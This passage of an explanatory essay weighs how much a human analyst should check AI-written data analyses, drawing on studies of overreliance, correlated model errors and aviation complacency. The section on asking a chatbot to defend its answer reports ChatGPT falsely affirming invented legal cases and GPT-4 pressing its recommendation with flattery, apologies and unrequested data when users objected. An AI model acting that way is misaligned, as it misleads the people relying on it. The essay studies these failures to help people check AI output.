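Suppose the analyst also has to write the budget recommendation by the end of the day, so each minute of her time is worth twice as much as on an ordinary day. A check is now worth running only if it avoids at least two minutes of loss for each minute it takes. Reconciling and counting rows still pass easily, but recomputing a region avoids only 1.8, so she skips it. On the estimates in the table, she checks for eight minutes instead of 20, and 6 percent of such analyses go out wrong instead of 5 percent.

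Dropping the third check is a close call, since it would be worth running if it caught an error in 1.2 percent of analyses. Keeping the other two is a clearer choice, because a minute would have to become more than six times as valuable before she should skip the row counts, and 18 times as valuable before she should skip the ledger.

If she finds an error, redoing the analysis will also take four hours when time is scarce. Counting those hours double lowers the saving per error from 36 hours to 32. That reduces every figure in the last column by a ninth but doesn't change the decision.

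### Preparing the checks before the AI system runs

A check also moves up the order if it takes less time. If the AI system prints the number of rows before and after each join along with its answer, looking at the counts might take one minute instead of five. The check would then be worth 32 minutes for each minute spent on it, which is more than reconciling is worth.

Before she asks her question, the analyst can look up the ledger total and write down tests that the query has to pass, such as that every order appears exactly once after the join with addresses. The evidence that this saves time is indirect. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted software development, reports that senior developers insist on small changes bounded by tests, while juniors accept output that passes superficial checks. This shows what experienced developers think is worth doing, but it doesn't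 measure the benefit.

Another reason to choose the tests before seeing the answer is that the answer can change what looks right, as it did for the participant in the returned-products case who worked out what to expect from the AI's own explanation. Writing down a guess first may not be enough to prevent this. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, asked 48 people what they believed about a data-analysis question, showed them AI-generated analyses, and then asked again. People who saw a single analysis with an extreme result moved too far toward it, even though they had just stated their own view. The ledger total is a better point of comparison than a guess because the AI system's answer can't change it.

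### Looking at the steps in between

The two bars in the final chart don't show that some customers have two addresses. A table with one row per customer, listing the number of addresses, orders and dollars, would show this at once. The analyst can ask for such a table, as long as the query produces it and the AI system doesn't just describe it.

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested a more thorough version of this idea in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*. They built a code editor that displays the values of variables beside each line and updates them as the user edits. Of their 17 participants, mostly students, eight used the live display. The other nine used the same editor without it, so they had to run the code and print any values they wanted to see.

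Participants had ten minutes for each of two tasks and received five AI-written solutions to each. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie. All five solutions to this task were wrong. The other task was to compute statistics from a table of dog data with missing values, and two of the five solutions were right.

Six attempts to judge the solutions failed, all in the group without the display. Three people accepted a letter-pair solution that handled ties wrongly. One of them hadn't run the code, and another had relied on a code comment that described the order as alphabetical. On the dog table task, three people ran out of time before working out which solutions were right. For each task, a difference this large between the groups would arise by chance about one time in five, so this is only weak evidence that the display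 prevents mistakes.

The evidence is better on how the display helps. Five of the eight people with the display found the problem with ties by looking at intermediate values, where they could see two pairs with the same count. Only one person without the display found it that way. On the dog table, people with the display typically spent 14 percent of their time reading the proposed solutions, compared with 30 percent for the others, and they found the task less demanding and less frustrating. But they didn't finish either task significantly faster.

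Both tasks were small and self-contained. Ferdowsi and colleagues point out that live displays need small inputs and have trouble with complex programs, so the analyst couldn't simply use one on a company database. She could instead run the query on ten customers, including one with two addresses and another with a "canceled" order.

Other tools do some of this sorting for the user. In *Co-audit*, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) use the term for any tool that helps a person double-check AI output. One of their examples, a spreadsheet tool called ColDeco, splits an AI-written calculation into helper columns, each with a plain-language description, and groups the rows by how the calculation treated them. When a program for abbreviating names fails on some rows, the user sees one group with abbreviations and another with missing values, and can look at an example from each. A similar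 tool could separate customers with one address from customers with two, so the analyst would need to trace only one customer from each group.

Gordon and colleagues also recommend steering people toward the most likely errors. They cite an experiment with an AI-powered search tool in which color-coding figures by the model's confidence helped people spot incorrect information faster. Their principles came out of a Microsoft workshop and are mostly untested, but one applies this section's rule to tools by requiring that a tool be worth the time people put into it each week. They warn that people may also rely too much on the checking tool.

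Some people won't use a checking tool at all. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers look for information with AI systems of their choice. None of those who chose Google's Gemini used its built-in double-check function.

### Finding out which assumptions matter

Intermediate tables don't help much in catching a wrong definition of "customer", because a query that uses the wrong definition still produces orderly tables. The analyst first has to realize that "customer" could have been defined differently. In the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people rarely thought of specific alternatives on their own when asked what they would try next.

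Showing people several defensible analyses did help. They relied less on extreme results and ended up closer to the middle of the range, though they also found the material harder to take in. Nine analyses were hardly better than three, so a small sample seems to be enough. This fits Fok and Weld's conjecture about the maze with three exits.

For the revenue analysis, the analyst can ask for the result under two definitions of a customer, which takes a minute or two. The winning region turns out to depend on the definition, so the call to finance is clearly worth making. If West had won under both definitions, she could have skipped the call.

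This works only if the alternatives include the one that matters. The experiment drew on a set of analysis choices that experts had validated, but an AI system that starts from a wrong assumption about the business may offer three alternatives that all depend on it.

Asking people to think about assumptions without computing anything takes less work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving their final judgment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

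The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the "what if" group accepted it most often. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference between the assumptions group and the group with no questions was not.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and between tasks, makes the assumptions group look worse. Its odds of a correct judgment were less than half those of the group with no questions. The analysis also makes tasks with planted errors look easier to judge than those without, although the unadjusted figures show the opposite. The model may have had correct and incorrect judgments reversed, but Ghosh and colleagues accept its results as they stand. Until somebody resolves this, the experiment gives little reason to expect much from a general prompt to consider assumptions. Recomputing the result under a second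 definition gives the analyst more information than such a prompt.

### Using another AI system as the checker

A second AI system can redo the analysis in a minute, so it can be worth using even if it catches few errors. The main danger is that it makes the same mistake as the first. Repeating the run with the same model is an especially weak check, since coding agents that misread a problem tend to misread it the same way each time.

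Different models share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A model that grades a weaker one tends to overrate it because it marks their shared mistakes as correct.

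Asking several models the same question can still miss errors, because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority vote didn't always select that answer.

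Shared conventions cause some of these errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a panel of four models that was unanimously wrong on 6 of 198 science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. In one of the six, all four calculated the energy of a reaction correctly but gave it per mole, as chemists usually do, while the answer key gave it per gram. Two AI systems that both count only customers who ordered would likewise agree because they share a convention.

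Other evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether AI-generated work met a list of requirements. On average, the models' errors overlapped by only 16 percent for research reports and 21 percent for coding. This is compatible with the 60 percent figure, which counts only questions that both models got wrong. Two models may seldom fail on the same task but still tend to give the same wrong answer when both do.

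Disagreement between models is therefore a useful warning, at least if the checker is good enough. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that disagreement helped identify wrong answers even when the two models were the same size. But in one pairing, where the checker was only one percentage point more accurate than the model it checked, disagreement was worse than chance at identifying them.

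The analyst can estimate how much time a second model would save her. After she has reconciled the total and counted the rows, 6 percent of analyses are still wrong. Suppose, pessimistically, that a second model gives the same wrong result in 80 percent of those cases. Comparing the two results then exposes an error in 1.2 percent of analyses, which saves 26 minutes on average.

Suppose also that the comparison takes five minutes, that the second model alone is wrong in another 5 percent of analyses, and that settling any disagreement takes half an hour. The check then takes just under seven minutes on average and saves 3.8 minutes for each minute spent. That is a better return than recomputing a region, and the check is still worth running under the deadline. On an ordinary day, it stops being worthwhile only if the second model repeats about 95 percent of the remaining errors.

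It shouldn't replace the ledger and the row counts, though. *SQLens* (2025), a system for finding errors in AI-written database queries, combines tests against the database, which are better at finding structural errors and wrong values, with a language model's judgment, which is better at finding errors of logic. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (2025) tested models on 2,018 queries that experts had labelled and found that the models had limited success at spotting errors of meaning. Current models are probably better.

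An AI checker also shouldn't replace a person who knows the business. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated the criticisms that people and AI systems had made of 82 scientific papers. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21 percent of their criticisms, compared with 3 percent for pairs of human reviewers. But about a quarter of the AI criticisms raised something no human reviewer had mentioned. If checking data analyses is similar, the analyst will gain more from one AI checker and a call to finance than from three AI checkers.

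### Asking the chatbot to defend its answer

Typing "Are you sure?" into the same chat is the quickest check, but it can give false reassurance. Gordon and colleagues describe a lawyer who used ChatGPT to write a court filing and then asked it whether the cited cases were real. ChatGPT replied that they were and that he could find them in reputable legal databases. In fact, ChatGPT had invented them, and a judge fined him.

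Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a more systematic study of such exchanges. Researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick recorded 72 Boston Consulting Group employees using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Many of the 4,339 logged prompts asked the chatbot to clarify or justify its suggestions. The more the consultants objected, the more forceful its defenses of the original recommendation became. The recommendation stayed the same, but the first replies added statistics and later ones added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?*, a summary of the researchers' own article, adds that the chatbot gave users large amounts of data and analysis they hadn't asked for.

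Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. He adds that a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor. Both objections are reasonable, since newer models may give in more easily and a chatbot that stands by a defensible choice of brand isn't necessarily defending a mistake.

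The analyst gains little by asking the chatbot to defend its answer. If it argues equally well for right and wrong answers, she spends several minutes reading its argument and the chance of an error is still 10 percent. She learns no more by objecting if the chatbot gives in every time.

She should ask for something she can check herself, such as the row counts or the raw orders of ten customers. Walsh recommends checking facts outside the chat and having separate AI systems criticize the output. If she uses a second model, she should give it the question and the data but not the first answer, so that the first answer doesn't bias the second.

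### Redoing, narrowing or delaying

If the stakes are high enough to justify a full check, she should consider redoing the analysis by hand instead. After the first 20 minutes, finishing the full check takes 190 minutes, and redoing the analysis takes 240. Suppose the full check would leave 1 percent of analyses wrong, while redoing the analysis and comparing the result with the AI system's would leave 0.5 percent. The extra 50 minutes are then worthwhile if an error would waste more than about 170 hours. Redoing the analysis also makes sense if the query is so tangled that she would have to work out the whole analysis to understand it.

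Narrowing the question is often quicker. The analyst could ask whether the budget has to depend on revenue per customer. If total revenue is enough, the definition of a customer no longer matters. West leads East by $960,000 to $918,000, and she can compare both figures with the ledger in a few minutes. She could also keep the original question and make the more careful claim that West earns more per customer who ordered, while East earns more per customer on file. Both statements are true whatever the company means by "customer", and the people who set the budget can say which one they need.

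The benefit of delaying the decision is the time the extra checks would save, minus the time they take and any loss from waiting. In the basic example, the deadline left no time for a 12-minute check that would have saved 22 minutes, which is too little to justify postponing the decision. But if an error would waste 400 hours, finishing the full check takes 190 minutes and avoids an average loss of about 950. If she can't fit that into the afternoon, she should ask for another day unless the delay would lose the company more than about 13 hours of work.

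## How effort, stakes and deadlines change the amount people check

Under the break-even rule, the analyst should check more when a missed error would do more harm, and less when checking takes longer, the AI system is more accurate, or her time is scarce. Researchers have tested whether people behave this way, using puzzles and job applications instead of data analyses. Each task had a known right answer, so they could measure overreliance, which is how often people accept a wrong answer from an AI system.

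### Easier checks and higher pay

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests (83.5 percent). The mazes had 10, 25 or 50 cells on each side. Participants practiced with feedback, then worked through the test mazes without learning whether their answers were right.

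In the first study, 170 people saw only the AI system's suggested exit from a maze, and another 170 also saw a highlighted path to it. When the AI system was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake. The second study added 170 people who got the path as a written list of moves, which is much harder to follow. In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes, earning 1 cent for each right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

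The paper's estimates appear to be differences in log-odds. The table shows them as odds, the chance that someone accepts a wrong answer divided by the chance that they reject it.

| Change | Size of maze | Odds of accepting a wrong answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of easy, no path shown | | 53 times higher | 13 to 240 |
| Highlighted path instead of none | Easy | No clear difference | |
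| Highlighted path instead of none | Medium | No clear difference | |
| Highlighted path instead of none | Hard | 5.7 times lower | 2.4 to 16 |
| Highlighted path instead of written | Medium | 5.1 times lower | 1.7 to 16 |
| Highlighted path instead of written | Hard | 5.1 times lower | 2.0 to 13 |
| 50 cents per right answer instead of 1 cent | Hard | 2.5 times lower | 1.5 to 4.3 |

For example, a person who would accept half of the wrong answers on hard mazes without a highlighted path would accept about 15 percent of them with one. If she would accept half of them with 1 cent at stake, she would accept about 28 percent with 50 cents at stake.

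In the third study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made mistakes even easier to spot. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

The fifth study measured how much pay people would give up for easier checking. Its 76 participants chose between solving a maze for 100 credits with only the AI system's suggestion and solving one for fewer credits with a path as well. The offer for the easier option started at 50 credits and changed after each of five choices. People gave up 17 credits more for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones. On medium mazes, they gave up 19 credits (about 2 cents) more for a highlighted path than for a written one. These amounts are rough because the paper's formula can raise the offer after someone has accepted a lower one. Someone who takes the easier option at 50 credits and again at 25 is next offered 37.5.

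### Whether accepting wrong answers is a choice

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance on AI is partly a strategic choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer. On this view, explanations mostly failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. Fok and Weld made a similar argument about explanations that don't help people verify an answer. Some researchers had instead blamed biases, suggesting that people cling to the first answer they see or trust an AI system more because it offers an explanation.

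The written paths are some evidence against the trust explanation. People who saw them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no path, so merely showing an explanation didn't increase overreliance.

But most of the comparisons don't show that people chose how much to check. A bigger maze makes checking more tiring, but it also makes a mistake easier to miss for someone who tries just as hard. It therefore changes both the effort of checking and the detection rate in the break-even rule. The blue path may likewise have worked because nobody could overlook it. The bonus study is better evidence of a choice because the mazes were equally hard and only the rate of pay differed.

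It's harder to say whether the bonus had as much effect as it should have. The studies paid $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. If the AI system is wrong on a quarter of the mazes, finding and correcting every mistake is worth an average of 12.5 cents per maze at the higher bonus, or about 37 seconds of work. At the lower bonus of 1 cent, it is worth less than a second, so someone who cared only about money should have done almost no checking. Yet people still caught mistakes in the first three studies, which paid no bonus for right answers. Some participants said they enjoyed the mazes, which would have made checking feel like less work.

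Professionals may respond differently. An analyst isn't paid 50 cents for each correct chart, and if she sends the budget to the wrong region, she may not find out for months, if ever. Her AI system's mistakes are also harder to see than a maze route that goes through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues used explanations that always exposed the error, which they acknowledge real AI systems don't provide. They also cite a study of doctors who had no time for explanations of individual predictions and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical tests.

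The results may not even extend to ordinary reading. Before the maze studies, the same team started two experiments in which people answered questions about one or five Wikipedia paragraphs, but it saw no large effect and stopped both early. The team suggests that five paragraphs were too easy, because many participants said they just skimmed for key words. This explanation is reasonable, but checking an analysis involves a lot of reading, which people may skim too.

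### Recruiters with a better or worse AI system

By the same calculation, people should check a more accurate AI system less. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters, hired for an hour at their usual rates, which averaged about $40. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided which candidates to interview, based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew which decisions were correct. Recruiters could earn up to $20 more for accuracy.

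He randomly assigned each recruiter an AI system that was right about 75 percent of the time, one right about 85 percent of the time, a perfect one, or none. Recruiters learned from the instructions how accurate their system was, and they practiced with it on eight applications with feedback. The results cover the last 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

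| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Right decisions by the AI alone | | 75% | 85% | Nearly 100% |

As the calculation predicts, recruiters followed the better systems more than the worst one and spent less time on each application when using them. Dell'Acqua describes this as falling asleep at the wheel and concludes that recruiters with the 85 percent system were less accurate than those with the 75 percent system. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the share of right decisions differed by only one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The difference was clearer only on a 10-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence in each decision, with scores of about 7.2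 and 7.4 (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

Dell'Acqua also offers a model of why a better AI system could lead to worse decisions. Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and she can always find the right answer, but the effort takes 0.1 off that value. If the AI system's advice has a 12 percent chance of being wrong, she makes the effort and gets the answer right. If it has an 8 percent chance of being wrong, she follows it and is wrong 8 percent of the time. She makes more errors with the better system, but she is still better off, because her net benefit rises from 0.90 to 0.92. In the earlier formula for the best checking time, a better AI system left the share of undetected errors unchanged. The results differ because she could check a little less in that formula, whereas here she either investigates fully or doesn't investigate at all.

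The recruiters in the experiment were in a different position because their own effort was far from perfect. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85 percent system would have done much better without them. For every 100 applications, the recruiters' changes to its advice introduced about 11 more mistakes than they corrected. With the 75 percent system, their changes made almost no net difference. Their problem was therefore overriding good advice. A recruiter who accepted all of the 85 percent system's advice without checking it would have been about 10 percentage points more accurate than her colleagues.

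Recruiters were told that the perfect system was right more than 99 percent of the time, but they still rejected 15 percent of its advice. The system raised accuracy by 14.3 points among recruiters with little experience of AI advice, but by only 7.9 points among those with more. Those with more experience may have learned to trust their own judgment when they should have accepted the advice.

Collins also questions whether the recruiters were responding to the systems' stated accuracy or to the wording of the descriptions. The 85 percent system was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the 75 percent system as having performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The experiment can't separate the two effects. Collins expects the differences in time and effort to replicate but doubts that the difference in the recruiters' accuracy would.

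### Working against a clock

Time pressure is harder to study because people can respond to it in several ways. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) asked people recruited online to choose medicines for sick aliens. Participants saw each alien's symptoms and a set of rules for working out which medicine would treat the most of them. The AI system recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, a correct but inferior one 20 percent, and a wrong one 20 percent.

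The first experiment had 159 participants and four five-minute sessions. In half the sessions, one timer counted down the session and another counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien. Participants could exceed the 60 seconds without penalty. Some saw the AI system's advice at the start, while others had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. In the table, an inferior medicine counts as half right, and overreliance includes accepting an inferior or wrong medicine.

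| When people saw the advice | Timers | Seconds per alien | Score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | No | 48 | 74% | 51% |
| At the start | Yes | 39 | 72% | 56% |
| After their own answer | No | 65 | 75% | 37% |
| After their own answer | Yes | 56 | 75% | 42% |
| Never | No | 63 | 58% | |
| Never | Yes | 41 | 59% | |

The increase in overreliance among people who saw the advice at the start was small enough that it could have been due to chance. But participants who had worked with timers kept up the faster pace after the timers disappeared, so Swaroop and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 316 new participants worked for 20 minutes either with timers throughout or without them. This time, people who saw the advice at the start relied on bad advice significantly more under time pressure (p = 0.008).

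In the first experiment, people who saw the advice at the start scored slightly lower with timers but finished each alien nine seconds sooner, so they earned about 1.11 points a minute, compared with 0.93 without timers. Although they relied on bad advice more often, working faster was the better strategy if the aim is to treat as many aliens as possible. It might be a bad strategy if a wrong medicine killed the patient.

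In another experiment, time pressure had the opposite effect. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long people could initially look at a problem and how long they had to make their final decision. People followed the AI system's suggestions more when they had longer to make the final decision. They generally stuck to their initial answers, and the effect of the initial viewing time depended on the task.

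People in a hurry may keep whichever answer came first, whether it was the AI system's or their own. This would explain the results of both experiments, though neither tested it directly. Swaroop and colleagues expected something like this because earlier research found that people under time pressure adjust too little from the first number they see. The analyst usually sees the AI system's chart before she has her own answer, so a deadline would push her toward accepting it.

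### "Cognitive surrender" with deadlines and with pay

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested both a deadline and a reward for accuracy on similar puzzles. Their puzzles come from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

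Participants solved seven puzzles and could ask GPT-4o for help in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation either way. In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. The other 238 could use it and got 71.0 percent right when it was set to answer correctly, but 31.5 percent when it was set to answer wrongly. They opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles, and when they got wrong advice there, they followed it 80 percent of the time.

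That 80 percent probably overstates how often people stopped thinking. The chatbot's wrong answer was always one that people tend to reach on their own, so some participants would have given it anyway. Others may have tried to check the answer and missed the mistake. Shaw and Nave count both as surrender. Accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower than among people who had no chatbot, which is a better measure of the harm the wrong advice did.

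The second experiment gave 228 of 485 participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. In the third, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. In the table, "frequent users" are people who opened the chat on at least two puzzles.

| | No deadline | 30-second deadline | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
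|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice after opening the chat | 80.3% | 67.4% | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice after opening the chat | 74.6% | 72.3% | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Accuracy on a puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Frequent users' accuracy when the chatbot was right | 80.0% | 71.3% | 77.2% | 84.8% |
| Frequent users' accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% | 26.8% | 40.6% |

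Pay and feedback led people to follow right advice slightly more often and wrong advice much less often, so the gap between the two rates grew from about 8 to 35 percentage points. The deadline made people worse at correcting wrong advice, though it didn't make them follow it more often. In Shaw and Nave's pooled experiments, the deadline cut the share of wrong advice that people both rejected and replaced with the right answer by about 12 percentage points, to 6 percent. Pay and feedback raised that share by about 19 points, to 37 percent.

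The experiment can't show whether pay or feedback made the difference, because the same people got both. In the calculation, pay raises the loss from an error, while feedback helps people estimate how often the chatbot is wrong. In the maze study, which varied only pay, making the bonus 50 times as large reduced overreliance moderately. *Comparing fast thinking and slow thinking*, a study of reasoning without AI, found that paying for accuracy helped a little and having to answer fast hurt more. But in Shaw and Nave's experiments, pay with feedback raised accuracy on the puzzles without the chatbot by more than the deadline lowered it. Feedback may therefore explain much of that gain, perhaps because it alerted people that the obvious answers were wrong.

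Even with pay and feedback, people followed more than half of the wrong advice. This could still be rational. Always copying a chatbot that is right half the time gives 50 percent right answers. Participants with pay and feedback got 64 percent right on the puzzle they solved without the chatbot, so solving every puzzle themselves would have earned them about 3 cents more per puzzle on average than always copying, plus slightly better odds in the lottery. At the rate the maze studies paid, 3 cents is worth about nine seconds of work. Shaw and Nave also say that deferring to an AI system can be the best choice when it is better at the task.

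The confidence ratings are stronger evidence of a mistake, because someone who knowingly skips a check should be less sure of her answer. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for those without it. Only part of that increase was justified, since the chatbot raised accuracy from about 46 to 51 percent when averaged over right and wrong advice. People who had received more wrong answers from the chatbot weren't noticeably less confident.

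### What a deadline does to judgment

A deadline makes each minute more valuable, so it is reasonable to skip the least useful checks. But the deadline may also make people worse at recognizing which outputs need checking, which has no such justification. The two effects can look alike because in both cases people check less and more errors get through.

By the earlier estimates, an analyst with a deadline should reconcile the total with the ledger, count the rows after each join, and stop after eight minutes. About 6 percent of her analyses are then wrong when she sends them, compared with 5 percent without the deadline. If the pressure instead leads her to spend those eight minutes rereading the AI system's summary, nearly 10 percent may be wrong. Someone who knew only that she checked for eight minutes couldn't tell which she had done.

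The timers in the alien experiment come closest to isolating the effect of time pressure itself. People with and without timers had the same 20 minutes and the same instruction to treat as many patients as possible, so a minute was worth the same to both groups. The timers still increased reliance on bad advice, which a higher value of time can't explain. Pressure may have impaired people's judgment, but the timers' recommended pace of 60 seconds per alien could also explain the increase. Some participants may have taken it as a sign that the researchers cared more about speed, and others may have realized that they had been working too slowly.

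Shaw and Nave's deadline ruled out slow checks, because an answer after 30 seconds counted as wrong. A rough measure of people's judgment is how much more often they followed right advice than wrong advice. The difference was about 6 percentage points without the deadline, but with it people followed right advice about 5 points less often than wrong advice. That would mean they had completely stopped telling right advice from wrong, but the change could be chance (p = 0.10). People who opened the chat, got the right answer and ran out of time before entering it may also have been counted as rejecting it.

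An experiment could separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of time's value by first paying people for each minute they save, without showing a clock. People who can tell which checks are useful should check less, dropping the least useful checks first. The researchers could then add a countdown without changing the pay. If people then caught fewer errors per minute of checking, that would suggest the pressure had impaired their judgment.

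Until someone runs such an experiment, the analyst has good reason to decide on her checks well before the deadline. She loses little by planning early, and if pressure does affect her judgment, she will already have a list she made before she was under it.

### How closely people follow the calculation

As the calculation predicts, people check more when checking gets easier and when right answers pay more, and they check less when the AI system is more accurate. The size of these changes fits the calculation less well. The recruiters should have accepted nearly everything from the perfect system but didn't, and the timers changed people's behavior even though a minute was worth the same as before.

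People also need to know how often the AI system is wrong. The recruiters read its accuracy in their instructions and tested it in practice rounds. The maze participants also practiced with feedback. In Shaw and Nave's first two experiments, nobody told participants how often the chatbot was wrong or whether their answers were right. An analyst is usually in a similar position because she rarely learns about errors she didn't look for.

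Someone deciding how much to check may also misjudge how long checking takes, because people tend to mistake saving effort for saving time. They can therefore weigh the drawbacks of checking against its benefits sensibly and still check the wrong amount.

People also differ a great deal when they face the same costs and rewards. In the alien experiments, Swaroop and colleagues could use people's behavior in the first half of the session to predict who would rely heavily on bad advice in the second half. In Shaw and Nave's pooled results, people who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow wrong advice than to correct it. People who enjoy thinking or who scored higher on a short intelligence test were more likely to correct it.

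Some of these differences can be reasonable. Someone who finds checking unpleasant or isn't good at it has reason to do less of it, because it is a greater burden for her. Trust is a good reason to check less only if it reflects how accurate the AI system has been on similar work. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, the chatbot was wrong about equally often for everyone, so people who trusted it more had no better reason to.

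A manager who wants better checking could tell the analyst when a recommendation is especially important, since the maze study suggests that higher stakes would help somewhat. But if the analyst thinks the AI system is almost never wrong, she may still see little reason to check, so the manager should also tell her what past checks have found.

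## Telling a sensible bet from complacency

Aviation researchers have argued for decades about how to tell complacency from good judgment. A pilot who pays little attention to an autopilot may be neglecting it or have more useful things to look at.

### Complacency in the cockpit

In 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were trying to work out why a landing-gear light hadn't come on. Nobody noticed in time that the autopilot had stopped holding altitude, and the plane crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing about 100 people. In 1976, Billings and colleagues at NASA, who were classifying pilots' reports of dangerous incidents, defined complacency as self-satisfaction that can make people less vigilant because they assume, without good reason, that all is well.

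That definition describes a state of mind, which an investigator can only guess at. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), uses a working definition based on behavior. As Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) restate it in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a person monitoring an automated system is complacent if she does so less often than some standard requires and performs worse as a result.

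The best-known evidence comes from a simple flight simulation in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do three tasks at once: keep a moving target centered with a joystick, manage the fuel in several tanks, and watch engine gauges. An automated system was supposed to correct abnormal engine readings, and participants had to step in when it didn't.

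For some participants, the system corrected a constant share of faults, either 87.5 or 56.25 percent, while for the others it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. People noticed 33 percent of the system's failures when its reliability was constant and 82 percent when it varied. In a second experiment, watching the gauges was the only task, and people noticed nearly every failure even though reliability was constant.

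Real automation fails much less often than that, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the system fail only once in a 30-minute session. Only about half of the people who were also doing the other tasks noticed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it near the end of the session.

From this and later work, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't cure it. An analyst who has to write a recommendation by the end of the day is in a similar position, because checking the query takes time away from writing.

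### Would an ideal observer have missed it too?

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected that such experiments don't show that people monitored too little. Looking at the engine gauges takes attention away from the joystick and the fuel. If the automation is fairly reliable, attending mostly to the other tasks may give the best overall result, even though it means missing some failures. Moray and Inagaki argued that researchers must first work out how much an optimal observer would monitor, and can infer complacency only if people monitor less than that.

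Suppose an abnormal reading stays on the screen for ten seconds, and the best way to divide attention among the three tasks allows one look at the gauges every 30 seconds. Someone who follows that schedule perfectly will catch one failure in three, about as many as the participants with constant reliability did. Likewise, the analyst will miss half of the errors even if the 20-minute check is her best choice.

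The objection still applies despite the nearly perfect detection in the second experiment. People with nothing else to do lose nothing by watching the gauges, so complacent and sensible people should both do well.

The difference between detection rates of 33 and 82 percent is harder to explain as good judgment. The system failed about as often, averaged over the two constant rates, as it did when its reliability varied, so an observer who knew the rates would have had about as much reason to look in both cases. But participants had to learn the rates by watching. When reliability keeps changing, each look also helps a person find out how well the system is working now, so some extra looking is sensible. The detection rates alone are not enough to determine whether this benefit justifies such a large difference.

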